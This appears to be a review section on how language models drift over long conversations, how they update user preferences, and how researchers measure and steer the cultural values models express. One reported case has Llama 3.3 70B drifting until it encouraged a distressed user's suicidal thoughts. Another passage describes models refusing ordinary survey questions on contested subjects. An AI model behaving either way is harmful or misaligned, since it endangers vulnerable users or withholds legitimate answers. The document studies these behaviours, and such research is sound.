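Many researchers expect drift to build up as a conversation gets longer. Dongre and colleagues argue that it settles at a stable level instead. At each turn they measured D, the KL divergence between a model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference for staying on task. They then fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

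Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ

The change is zero when D = −a/b. In a rewriting task with increasingly conflicting instructions, the fit for LLaMA-3.1-8B gave a = 29.202 and b = −1.432, so

Dₜ₊₁ = 29.202 − 0.432Dₜ

If D starts at an illustrative value of 10, the next values are 24.9, 18.5, 21.2 and 20.0. They alternate above and below 20.4, getting closer to it each time.

Random variation around a fixed level would give a slope b of about −1, because an ordinary value usually follows an unusually high one. The slopes for GPT-4.1 and LLaMA-3.1-70B were −0.96 and −1.05, so a negative b does not by itself show that anything pulls the model back on task. The level also reflects more than drift, because two different models give different probabilities even in the first turn.

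The task lasted only eight turns, too few to rule out a slow growth in drift. The untrained patient in Abdulhai and colleagues' study was still losing consistency between 40 and 60 lines. It is safer to conclude that drift does not always grow quickly and that its course depends on the task.

Reminders helped more clearly in a second test, where models played customers of shops and airlines. Restating the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered average divergence by 6% to 12%. A judge's average ratings rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 on a scale of 1 to 5. Some models started drifting again after a reminder.

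In the rewriting task, the estimated stable level with reminders fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for the 8B model but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B model. The 8B estimate is unreliable because in its fitted equation, Dₜ₊₁ = 42.927 − 1.444Dₜ, each swing is 44% larger than the last, so the values would never settle at 17.6.

### Deciding when a user's preference has changed

Reminding an assistant of a user's preferences is only useful if they are still accurate. The assistant has to update its stored preferences when the user changes their mind, but not after every passing remark. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called CORE for deciding when to update them.

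CORE keeps a probability for each possible value of a preference. When a new message arrives, it estimates how relevant the message is, how ambiguous it is and how strongly it conflicts with the stored belief. It then chooses one of three actions:

- Commit, which revises the stored belief.
- Defer, which leaves the belief unchanged because the evidence is relevant but unclear. The model may ask a question.
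- Ignore, which leaves the belief unchanged because the message is irrelevant or explicitly temporary.

If CORE commits, the new belief in value v is

bₜ(v) ∝ bₜ₋₁(v) · exp(g · Δ(v))

Here Δ(v) is the strength of the evidence for v, and g, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the update. For the other two actions, g is 0.

Suppose the stored belief gives "prefers short answers" a probability of 0.8 and "prefers detailed answers" 0.2. The user makes three offhand remarks that an answer was rather brief, each with an evidence score of 0.5 for detail. A system that always updated with g = 1 would raise the probability of detail to 0.53 and switch to detailed answers. CORE could defer the update all three times and keep the probability at 0.2. If the user then says, "From now on, give me the details", and this request has a score of 3 and g = 0.9, the probability of detail rises to 0.79.

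Zhang and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to use CORE. On ALOE, a test of adapting to preferences that emerge during a conversation, a judge gave it 82.9%, compared with 75.8% for RLPA, the best competing method on the same model. On PersonaChat, CORE scored 76.5% and RLPA scored 65.1%.

They also built a stress test called PERSIST. Its conversations first establish a preference, then introduce vague or temporary cues, and finally apply pressure, such as an appeal to authority or a claim of urgency. With CORE, responses respected the established preference 80.8% of the time and resisted unsupported pressure 76.4% of the time, compared with 71.9% and 66.1% for RLPA. CORE wrongly committed conflicting evidence in about 11% of cases. When pressure came before the user had established any preference, that rate rose to 20.9%, compared with 31.6% for RLPA.

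CORE can still update during a conversation. In a separate check, it adopted an explicit, lasting change immediately and a tentative one after the user confirmed it. But on ALOE it made the correct update in only 71.7% of the turns that called for one, compared with 68.8% for RLPA.

The same researchers designed the method and the stress test, and the test favours the kind of caution the method trains. The human evaluation is therefore useful support. Evaluators preferred CORE in 62 of 96 pairs of conversations and RLPA in 22, with 12 ties. However, these were controlled conversations of only 12 turns, whereas an assistant might store preferences over months.

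### Drift and the default character

Post-training gives a chat model a default character, the helpful assistant, and a model assigned another persona may gradually revert to it. Abdulhai and colleagues note that simulated patients with depression often become cheerful after a few turns, and suggest that training for helpfulness contributes to this. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loss of unusual opinions, such as a climate activist's support for nuclear energy.

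A model can also drift from its default character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal states of three open models as they played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and as they answered normally. They subtracted the average state for the roles from the average for normal answers to get a direction called the assistant axis. A reply's position along this axis shows how close the model is to its default character.

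The models stayed near the assistant end during coding and other well-defined tasks, but moved away from it when users made emotional disclosures or asked the model to reflect on its own nature. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues prevented this with activation capping, a form of activation steering that adjusts the model's internal state only when it leaves its normal range along the axis. They report fewer harmful or bizarre replies without a loss of ability, but the method requires access to the model's internals as it runs.

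When models converse without a human, each may drift towards its own kind of reply. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports debates in which models argued with copies of themselves for up to 20 turns on 20 controversial topics. Embeddings of the replies started close together and moved towards a different region for each model. Repeated runs ended in similar regions, and the pattern remained when neither side had a position to defend.

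The paper's separation score is weaker evidence. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's replies. The numerator includes that spread, so the score cannot fall below 1, and two completely overlapping groups of equal spread would score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2.

When different models debated, they influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku drew its partners towards its own style, which included commenting on the debate itself, while GPT-4.1 nano changed easily. The character a model drifts towards depends on the model, the topic and its partner.

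Part of the partner's influence comes from the way chat software labels each line as the user's or the assistant's, which can confuse a model that plays the user. Luo and Laban stored the real speaker of each line and relabelled the history as "self" and "partner" before each model's turn. Human annotators found that, in conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, the share in which one speaker took on the other's role fell from 82% to zero.

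### A procedure for long conversations

No study has tested a complete system of this kind, but the results support the following steps.

1. **Store the fixed points outside the conversation.** Keep the instructions and persona word for word, much as a long story needs a record of its facts. List the model's important claims with their evidence, and the user's preferences with their date and scope. "I'm vegetarian" is lasting, while "no meat tonight" expires. Record who said each line.

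2. **Check for drift.** Use a program to check format and length after every reply. Every few turns, put fixed questions about the persona and instructions to a copy of the conversation, and compare the answers with the stored text. Check more often when the conversation becomes emotional or turns to the model itself.

3. **Remind the model when a check fails.** Restate the original rule, then check the next few replies, since drift can resume. If checks are too expensive, a reminder every three turns is a reasonable starting point. Dongre and colleagues used that spacing in both of their tests, but they did not compare it with any other.

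4. **Sort corrections by what supports them.** If the user disputes a fact without giving a reason, recheck the answer and keep it unless the check finds an error. If the user supplies evidence, assess its reliability and revise the answer if the evidence holds up. For preferences, the user's word is enough. Accept an explicit lasting change at once, and ask when it is unclear whether a remark applies only to the current task.

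5. **Replace what has changed.** Update the stored entry and note the reason, so that the next reminder does not restore the old version.

Before relying on a system to stay consistent over a long conversation, a developer should test it with both unsupported objections and valid corrections. A system that never changes its answers would withstand the objections but wrongly reject the corrections.

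## Measuring the cultural values a model expresses

Most researchers measure the cultural values a model expresses by asking it the questions from a values survey and comparing its answers with people's.

### Knowing a culture's values and expressing them

A model can describe Jordanian opinion accurately and still give advice that most Jordanians would reject. Suppose a user in Amman asks a model how most Jordanians feel about divorce, then asks whether she should leave her husband. The model's first answer depends on what it has learned about Jordan, but its advice depends on the values it expresses by default.

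Many tests of "cultural awareness" measure only knowledge. *MSQA* (2026) put 1,064 questions from 11 language groups to 21 models and found that fluency in a language can hide weak knowledge of its culture. *MAKIEVAL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked models to write short scenes, such as a person from China having dinner, and measured what share of the dishes came from that person's country. In one example, the English version mentioned Peking duck, while the Arabic version mentioned only rice and grilled meat. This tests whether a model knows Chinese food, but not how it would advise a Chinese family.

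*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) separated default values from knowledge by asking survey questions in three ways: about adults in general, about a named country, and about a named country in a given year. Only the first measures default values. When the prompt named a country, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two other recent models generally came close to that country's latest survey results. But their answers lagged several years behind and rarely reproduced shifts where a country's values had reversed direction.

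### Choosing a population

Most studies compare models with countries, because surveys publish results by country. But a national average can hide deep divisions. If half of a country's people rate the justifiability of abortion at 1 out of 10 and the other half rate it at 10, the average is 5.5. A model that always answered 5 or 6 would match that average, even though nobody in the country gave either answer.

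In *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models*, Pawar, Park and colleagues (2024) warn that datasets without detailed local information can oversimplify identities and erase cultural boundaries. Some recent studies therefore go beyond national averages. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) analyses ethnically uniform and ethnically diverse countries separately, and *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) examines other social factors in European survey data.

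Language is an even less precise guide to a user's values than country. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) treats Arabic in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco as three separate cases, and English in Britain, Kenya and the United States as three more. Membership in a smaller community, such as a religious minority, may indicate a user's values better than either country or language, but a national survey may include too few members of that community to estimate their views.

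### How ten answers become a point on a map

The usual source of data is the World Values Survey, which interviews representative samples of adults around the world. According to *Aligned but Flattened* (2026), the survey's seventh wave had 259 questions, which interviewers asked in local languages. Researchers often combine the survey with the European Values Study, which shares many of its questions.

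The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of these questions to place countries on a cultural map with two axes. Each question counts mainly towards one axis.

| Axis | Questions |
|---|---|
| Traditional to secular-rational | Importance of God, justifiability of abortion, national pride, respect for authority, qualities children should learn |
| Survival to self-expression | Happiness, trust in other people, justifiability of homosexuality, signing petitions, goals for the country |

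Survival values emphasise economic and physical security. Self-expression values emphasise tolerance, participation and quality of life.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, describe the calculation. First, each answer becomes a standard score, which measures how far it lies from the average respondent's answer:

z = (answer − survey mean) / survey standard deviation

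Next, a statistical method called principal component analysis finds two weighted sums of the ten scores that capture as much of the variation between people as possible. After a rotation that makes the axes easier to interpret, a fixed formula converts the sums, PC₁ and PC₂, into map coordinates:

x = 1.81 · PC₁ + 0.38

y = 1.61 · PC₂ − 0.01

A higher x means more self-expression, and a higher y means more secular values. A respondent with PC₁ = 1.5 and PC₂ = 0.3 is at about (3.10, 0.47). A country's position is the average of its respondents' positions. To place a model, researchers apply the same means, standard deviations and weights to its answers.

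The two axes account for only 39% of the variation in people's answers. Two models can therefore have the same position on the map but answer several questions differently.

### Where the GPT models landed

Tao and colleagues placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on a map of 107 countries and territories. They told each model to answer as "an average human being" or a similar figure, without naming a country. For every model except GPT-3, they averaged the results over ten such wordings.

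All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 0.45 from the Netherlands, but 4.10 from Jordan and 3.95 from Ghana. All five leaned strongly towards self-expression. They varied more on the secular axis, with no clear trend from older to newer models.

Naming a country in the prompt reduced GPT-4o's average distance from that country's position on the map from 2.42 to 1.57. For Jordan the distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36, so the model could reproduce Jordanian answers that it did not give by default. For Finland it rose from 0.20 to 2.43, so the model's default answers were closer to Finland's than the ones it gave when asked to answer as a Finn. A short default distance is therefore not evidence that a model can accurately reproduce a country's answers when asked.

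Tao and colleagues suggested three causes for the default position: a skewed training corpus, the use of English prompts, and the values of a development team based in the United States. Their experiment could not separate the effects of these causes.

### Whether a language brings its speakers' values

If English prompts were the cause, asking in another language should bring the answers closer to the values of that language's speakers. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested this in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They asked nine models to imagine surveying random people on a topic and to write down the replies. GPT-4.1-mini then labelled each reply as for, against or neither. A model's support for the topic was the share of replies labelled for, excluding those labelled neither, so seven for, one against and two neither gave 7/8, or 87.5%.

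They compared these figures with real survey results using a rank correlation, which equals 1 when the model and the population rank the topics in the same order of support.

Better language skills did not reliably bring closer agreement with local values. In Google's Gemma models, agreement rose with scores on multilingual tests in all four languages (Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese). In the OLMo models, from the research institute AI2, it did so only in Danish and Dutch. More capable OpenAI models showed no closer agreement in Danish and Dutch, and less in English and Portuguese.

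The best correlations were around 0.7. By a similar measure, most pairs of countries in the study correlate at 0.7 to 0.95, so one country's answers would usually predict another's at least as well as the best model did.

All nine models matched American values better than local ones in English and Portuguese, but only one did in Danish and none in Dutch. (For English, "local" meant the other English-speaking countries.) Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that models learn local values better from text in a language spoken mainly in one country.

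An earlier version of the same paper makes this explanation doubtful. In that version, Rystrøm and colleagues tested only the six Gemma and OpenAI models and found American bias in five of them in Dutch and in none in Portuguese, nearly the opposite of the published result. They changed the judge and the selection of questions between the two versions. The published paper does not explain the reversal, which shows how much a finding about national bias can depend on the scoring.

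### Separating signal from noise

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured how much of a model's apparent position is noise. They put the ten map questions to 12 models and built the map from 88 countries with complete data. Their 30 prompts combined ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person", with three tones. The standard prompts followed Tao and colleagues, the friendly ones invited honest thoughts, and the combative ones demanded a direct answer.

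For each model and question, they calculated three standard deviations:

- Seed spread is the variation over ten runs of the same prompt with different random seeds.
- Prompt spread is the variation over the 30 prompts.
- Between-model spread is the variation among the models' average answers to the question.

They combined these into a noise-to-signal ratio:

NSR = (seed spread + prompt spread) / between-model spread

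For example, when Gemma2-2B rated the importance of God from 1 to 10, its seed spread was 1.62 and its prompt spread was 1.52. The between-model spread was 1.90, so

NSR = (1.62 + 1.52) / 1.90 = 1.65

A ratio above 1 means that a model's answers vary more across runs and prompts than the models differ from one another. The ratio was above 1 in 49 (42%) of the 117 model-question pairs with enough answers to calculate it. The median was 0.87, and the highest was 5.56, for AceGPT-7B on abortion.

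The table gives each model's average position under the standard tone, together with its ratios.

| Model | Self-expression (x) | Secular (y) | Median ratio | Questions above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 0.00 | 2 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38 | −0.60 | 0.25 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 1 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 0.71 | 4 of 10 |
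| AceGPT-7B | – | – | 0.93 | 4 of 9 |
| Phi3-Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 | 0.99 | 5 of 10 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.88 | 2.11 | 1.10 | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 1.14 | 6 of 10 |
| Llama3.1-8B | – | – | 1.34 | 4 of 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 | 1.54 | 7 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 1.65 | 9 of 10 |

Changing the tone alone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 map units, a distance comparable to the gap between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11.

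The threshold of 1 is stricter than necessary because adding the two spreads assumes the worst case. If they are independent, the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which lowers Gemma's ratio to 1.17 and would move roughly a dozen of the 49 pairs below 1. The ratio also describes a single answer. Averaging ten independent runs would cut the error from Gemma's seed spread from 1.62 to about 0.51. Averaging over the 30 prompts helps less because their wordings are similar, so the measurements are not independent.

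The between-model spread depends on which models are in the study. Adding one with unusual answers would lower every other model's ratio without making their answers more stable. The spread between countries would be a better basis for comparison when claiming that a model resembles a particular country.

A low ratio does not make a position meaningful either. GPT-4o-mini gave almost the same answers every time, yet those answers placed it further towards self-expression than any other model. Nguyen and Ahmad therefore describe the ratio as a check of reliability (whether repeated measurements agree), not of validity (whether they measure the right thing).

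### Refusals are missing data

AceGPT-7B and Llama3.1-8B have no position on the map, which requires an answer to every question. Llama declined the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts, and AceGPT declined the one on national pride. In the ten random runs of a single prompt at a higher temperature, however, AceGPT gave five usable answers about national pride and Llama gave three about homosexuality.

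Models rarely refuse questions at random. Nguyen and Ahmad attribute refusals to safety training, which discourages opinions on contested subjects, where cultures differ most. Leaving out the refused questions would make a model look more neutral than it is, and recording a refusal as zero variation would make it look perfectly stable.

Rewording a question to avoid refusals can make the results noisier. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked AceGPT and the other models about "the role of God" because AceGPT had declined the survey's version. The reworded question was the noisiest of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45. When they restored the original wording, the median fell to 0.95.

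Human data has similar gaps. Tao and colleagues had to drop Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan because each had no valid responses to at least one of the ten questions. Daryani and colleagues found that missing questions were concentrated on sensitive subjects in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies. They kept countries with incomplete data and left each country's missing questions out of both its score and the model's. Requiring complete data, as Nguyen and Ahmad did, removes some of the societies furthest from the models' default values.

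### What the results imply about training data

Every model that Nguyen and Ahmad could place fell in the self-expressive half of the map, so the Western tilt appeared again. The average of the ten positions, (2.97, 0.59), is only 0.39 units from the one they quote for the earlier GPT models. That closeness is partly luck, since individual models are up to 3.8 units away. The two maps may also have different scales, because Nguyen and Ahmad calculated theirs from country averages, while Tao and colleagues used individual responses. The results support a lean towards self-expression, but not a position near any particular country.

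Nguyen and Ahmad challenge the idea that training data explains this lean. If it did, they argue, models trained for other cultures should move towards those cultures. The three Qwen models come from China and learned from a great deal of Chinese text, yet all three are on the self-expressive side. AceGPT had extra training on Arabic text, but it has no position because one of its answers is missing. When the researchers filled in that answer with the midpoint of the scale, only as an illustration, AceGPT's nearest neighbours were in East Asia and Eastern Europe. Nguyen and Ahmad conclude that the Western tilt may come as much from the survey method as from the training text.

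The evidence shows that a model's country of origin is a poor guide to its position, but it does not rule out training data as a cause:

- All the prompts were in English, which may call up what a model learned from English text. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), which used personal dilemmas, found that a switch to the local language made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, and left GPT-5.4's unchanged.
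- The Chinese and Arabic models had at most 7 billion parameters. Larger ones may behave differently.
- AceGPT's missing position is not evidence for or against any explanation.
- The argument looks at only one axis. China and Japan score high on secular values, and so did the two smaller Qwen models, though the largest did not.

Nobody outside the companies knows the exact mix of text most of these models were trained on, and the culture funnel suggests that the mix changes between training stages. A fairer test would be to train the same model on different mixes of text and question each version in several languages.

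### Changes of format

The models in that study were mostly small, but larger ones are also sensitive to how researchers ask questions. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, on 180 survey questions. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's text instead of its number. These changes often shifted a model's average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

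The answer options offered to a model can also affect the values it appears to express. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues later found a ranking too when every option favoured one country or the other. When they added "No preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries.

They then tested steerability, the ability to adopt a named country's views. With a standard instruction, the average distance between models and countries was 6.14 times the average distance between countries, and with an automatically optimised prompt it was 1.94 times. The first figure looks too high, because if countries typically differ by about 0.11, the models would be about 0.7 away from people on a typical question, further than random answers would be. Even at the lower figure, another country's answers would on average be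 closer to the named country's than the model's were.

Daryani and colleagues tested newer models, which did better at placing named countries. They also asked each model to estimate what percentage of the population would choose each option, instead of choosing one itself, which allows the model to represent disagreement.

Khan and colleagues also found that scores on one or two cultural dimensions barely predict how countries group together on all six they used. This was true of people as well as models, so a close match on a few questions is weak evidence of a match on the rest.

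The scoring formula can also change the result. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) found only a weak correlation between two common measures, the squared distance between answers and the KL divergence between distributions. In the divided country described earlier, a model that answered 5 half the time and 6 the other half would have the correct average but a completely wrong distribution. The paper also checks whether a model's answers to different questions correlate as people's do, for example whether more religious answers come with stricter ones on abortion.

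### Survey answers and ordinary writing

People's answers to value surveys correlate with some of their behaviour. Tao and colleagues caution against assuming that the same is true of models. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that the values models express in questionnaires frequently differ from those they express in open-ended conversations.

One reason may be that a model's statements about itself are not very specific to it. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which is not about culture, compared what models said they would do with what they did. A model's behaviour matched its own answers less closely (0.24) than it matched the answers other models gave about themselves (0.35).

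Models can express values in tasks that don't call for an opinion. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) describes tests from 2021 in which an early version of GPT-3 summarised laws, speeches and philosophical works. The model presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty and turned Angela Merkel's appeal for humanitarian treatment of refugees into a case for immigration control. It preserved the values in United Nations documents better. The examples are hand-picked and the model no longer exists, but a survey would have missed the problem.

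Khan and colleagues tried a hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist, and the models rated the versions. The ratings were no more stable than survey answers, so indirect tests need the same checks as surveys. Asking a model to explain its reasoning first greatly changed its ratings of letters with a long-term or short-term outlook, but barely changed its ratings of letters that differed in their attitude to hierarchy.

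None of these studies placed a model on the cultural map and then measured the values in its everyday writing on the same subjects. Until a study does, a model's position on the map is evidence of how it answers surveys, but only weak evidence of what advice it gives.

### A minimum protocol

1. State whether the test measures default values or knowledge of a population's values. Name the population and the survey year. To measure defaults, leave the country out of the prompt.

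2. Fix the questions, prompts, answer options and scoring formula before collecting any answers, as Khan and colleagues recommend. Keep the survey's wording, and use its official translation for each language tested.

3. Ask every question in at least two tones and ten wordings, with the options in both orders. Repeat one prompt at least ten times at the temperature that users will have. Nguyen and Ahmad needed only 400 queries per model for a similar design.

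4. Publish the average and spread for each question, and show the map position as a region instead of a point. Compare the spread with the differences between countries. If it is larger, do not say which country the model resembles.

5. Count refusals separately for each question. If a question has no usable answers, calculate the position once with the lowest option and once with the highest, and report both.

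6. Compare the model with two simple substitutes: a neighbouring country's answers, and the same middling answer for every country. The second matters because *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for different countries bunched together near the middle of the scale. A model that does no better than these has not shown that it can represent the population.

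7. Test the same subjects in the kind of writing the model will do, such as advice or summaries. Have people from the target population rate a sample without knowing which model or prompt produced it, and check any automatic judge against their ratings.

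## Steering a model toward a specified culture's values

A developer can try to narrow the measured gap between a model's answers and a chosen population's by changing the prompt, the model's internal states, its weights or the reward used in training. Methods later in this list need more access and more data but do not always work better.

### Naming a country

The simplest method is to add one sentence to the prompt, such as "You are a citizen of Jordan." Tao and colleagues found that a similar instruction brought GPT-4o closer to the average country on the cultural map. Eren, Cook and colleagues repeated the experiment with five open models in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026). When the prompt named no country, all five fell on the self-expressive side of the map. Naming one reduced the average distance for every model.

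The sentence supplies no facts about Jordan. It makes the model use whatever it learned about Jordanians in training, including any stereotypes.

### Searching for a better prompt

A program can also search for the wording that works best. Eren and colleagues used DSPy, a software framework that treats a prompt as something to optimise:

1. A second model, the proposer, writes several instructions for answering as a person from a given country.
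2. The model under study answers the ten map questions with each instruction, once for every country in a training set.
3. The program places the answers on the map and calculates the average distance from the real populations.
4. It keeps the instructions with the lowest distance and uses the results to guide the search.

For an instruction θ and N training countries, the quantity to minimise is

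J(θ) = (1/N) Σ_c ‖μ_c(θ) − ν_c‖

where μ_c is the model's position when it answers for country c, and ν_c is the position of that country's people. The researchers then tested the winning instruction on countries that had played no part in the search.

They tried two search algorithms, each with a small and a large proposer. The table gives average distances in map units, and its last column shows the best of these four combinations.

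| Model | No country | Country named | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The optimised prompt did better than the simple sentence on four of the five models, but worse on Llama 3.3. Across all four combinations, however, optimised prompts did better in only 8 of 20 comparisons. Only the test results show which combination is best, so a developer who tries just one should expect a smaller gain.

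The average gap can shrink even if the gap for some countries grows. The program also scores only a country's average position, so middling answers can score well for a country whose people are divided. All the questions were in English and had fixed answer options, so the gains may not carry over to advice or summaries.

### Steering the internal states

Prompted models often refuse value questions or answer them neutrally. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) replaced the survey questions with dilemmas. For the question of how important religion is, for example, they described a company that wants to swap religious holidays for elective ones and asked the model to support or oppose the change. Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted the dilemmas, which covered the ten map questions in family, workplace and legal settings. They selected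 600, half for finding the steering direction and half for testing.

The model never writes an answer. The researchers read the raw scores that it gives to the tokens "A" and "B", and convert them to a probability:

P = exp(z₊) / (exp(z₊) + exp(z₋))

Here z₊ is the score for the secular or self-expressive option and z₋ is the score for its opposite. If z₊ is 2 and z₋ is 1, P is 0.73. The researchers shuffled which option was labeled A, averaged P over many dilemmas and rescaled the average to the survey's range to place the model on the map.

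To find a steering direction, they gave the model each training dilemma twice, once with each option attached, and recorded its internal states, a⁺ and a⁻. The average difference is the direction v:

v = (1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

Subtraction removes most of what the two texts share, such as the workplace and the holidays, and leaves the contrast in values. During use, the program changes the state h at four chosen layers:

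h′ = h + αv

The strength α sets how far to push along the direction. The direction contains no information about any country, so the researchers chose α separately for each target by trying values from 0 to 0.6 on some of the training dilemmas. They also combined steering with a prompt that described a typical resident by giving the answer closest to the national average on each question.

They tested small versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, with 3 to 4 billion parameters, on Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. The table gives the distance from the population's position for two of these countries.

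| Model and target | Default | Profile in the prompt | Profile and steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Denmark | 2.14 | 1.19 | 1.63 |
| Gemma, India | 3.66 | 2.55 | 0.75 |
| Llama, Denmark | 1.71 | 1.68 | 1.30 |
| Llama, India | 2.45 | 2.20 | 1.86 |
| Qwen, Denmark | 2.08 | 2.03 | 0.48 |
| Qwen, India | 3.59 | 2.40 | 0.63 |

The combination significantly reduced the distance for every model and country except Gemma on Denmark, where the profile alone did better. Giving only the country's name helped significantly in just one of 12 cases. Llama moved much less than the other two models.

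Steering also reduced accuracy somewhat. On a general knowledge test, Gemma's score fell from 60.8% to 53.6% with the profile and steering, although the profile alone had already lowered it to 56.2%. Qwen's score fell by 3.4 points and Llama's by one.

The happiness scale was probably reversed in the target profiles, which describe the typical Dane as "Not very happy" and the typical Mexican as "Not at all happy", although people in both countries usually report being happy. Part of the distance between the models and the populations may also reflect the difference between the tests, because the models' positions come from dilemmas and the populations' positions come from survey answers.

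Dang and colleagues gave both the survey and the dilemmas to 65 people in Vietnam to check how well the two tests agree. They count six of the ten values as validated, but one of the six, trust, had a negative correlation, so people who scored higher on trust in the survey tended to choose the less trusting option in the dilemmas.

### Why moving one value moves another

Ideally, a push toward self-expression would leave secular values unchanged. Dang and colleagues found that it did not, and measured this entanglement as

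E = |movement along the other axis| / |movement along the intended axis|

With steering alone, E was between 0.72 and 0.81. Adding the profile lowered it to 0.53 for Llama, but only to 0.73 and 0.74 for the other two models.

Two arrows that are not at right angles behave the same way. Suppose a model's internal state has only two numbers, the direction for self-expression is u = (1, 0), and the direction for secular values is s = (0.6, 0.8). Both arrows have length 1. Adding u moves the state by 1 along u, but also by

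u · s = 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6

along s, so E is 0.6. Removing the shared part gives a new direction:

w = u − 0.6s = (0.64, −0.48)

Since w · s = 0, pushing along w doesn't change secular values. It also moves self-expression less than u does, because w · u is only 0.64. Moving self-expression by a full unit takes a push 25% longer than u, and stronger pushes make the text less fluent. In a real network the correction might only partly work, because the same push had different effects in family, workplace and legal dilemmas.

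The two axes are also correlated across real countries, with a coefficient of 0.474. If both axes have the same spread, a country one unit higher on one axis is about half a unit higher on the other, on average. By that comparison, the models' values were more tightly linked than those of real countries.

Steering a model toward secular values also steers it toward self-expression values. This matters most for countries where the two don't go together. Several countries in Eastern Europe, for example, combine secular values with survival values, so the shift toward self-expression moves the model away from their values.

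### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Fine-tuning makes a change permanent, but the change may spread beyond the intended group. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, compared models with 63 groups of people from China, Slovakia and the United States, defined by country, sex, age and education. They asked each model 100 times to rate, as a member of each group, how important God is on a scale from 1 to 10.

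They measured the gap with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. For a ten-point scale,

W = (1/9) Σₖ |F(k) − G(k)|, with k from 1 to 9

where F(k) and G(k) are the shares of people and of model answers at or below k. If half of a group answers 1 and half answers 10, a model that always answers 5 scores 0.5, even though its average is almost right.

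For each of two models, researchers picked the five groups whose survey answers the model matched worst. They then fine-tuned the model on those groups' most common answers to other survey questions, leaving out everything about religion. Training took less than 15 minutes on one processor. For Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, all five groups were American, and the distance between the model's answers and theirs fell by an average of 16.8%.

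Czolgowski and Iyasele interpret this as cultural knowledge that carried over to a new question. But the distance also fell for 20 of the 23 Slovak groups, and among the Americans outside the training data, it fell for half and rose for the other half. It rose by an average of 50% for Chinese groups, most of whose members gave low answers. A general shift toward higher numbers would explain all of this. After training, the five worst-matched groups were all Chinese people aged 50 or over.

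The same method made Qwen3-4B worse, by an average of 13.9%, on the five Chinese groups the method was meant to help. All these results come from a single question, but they are a good reason to check every group separately after training. Neither model changed significantly on average across all the groups outside the training data.

Fine-tuning a model on answers from many countries at once avoids favouring one country but can make the model's answers for different countries too similar. *Aligned but Flattened* describes six models fine-tuned on answers from 14 countries. Their similarity to real respondents rose by roughly 2 to 12 points out of 100. However, their diversity scores, which measure the average difference between answers given for people from different countries, fell from 18–31 to below 11. Real people scored 37.9.

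The paper suggests that neural networks favour simple solutions, but the similarity score also favours uniform answers. If 60% of a group says yes and 40% says no, a model that always says yes will match a randomly chosen member 60% of the time, while one that says yes 60% of the time will match only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A developer who picks the version with the highest score will therefore tend to pick one that ignores the minority.

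### Training data from the model itself

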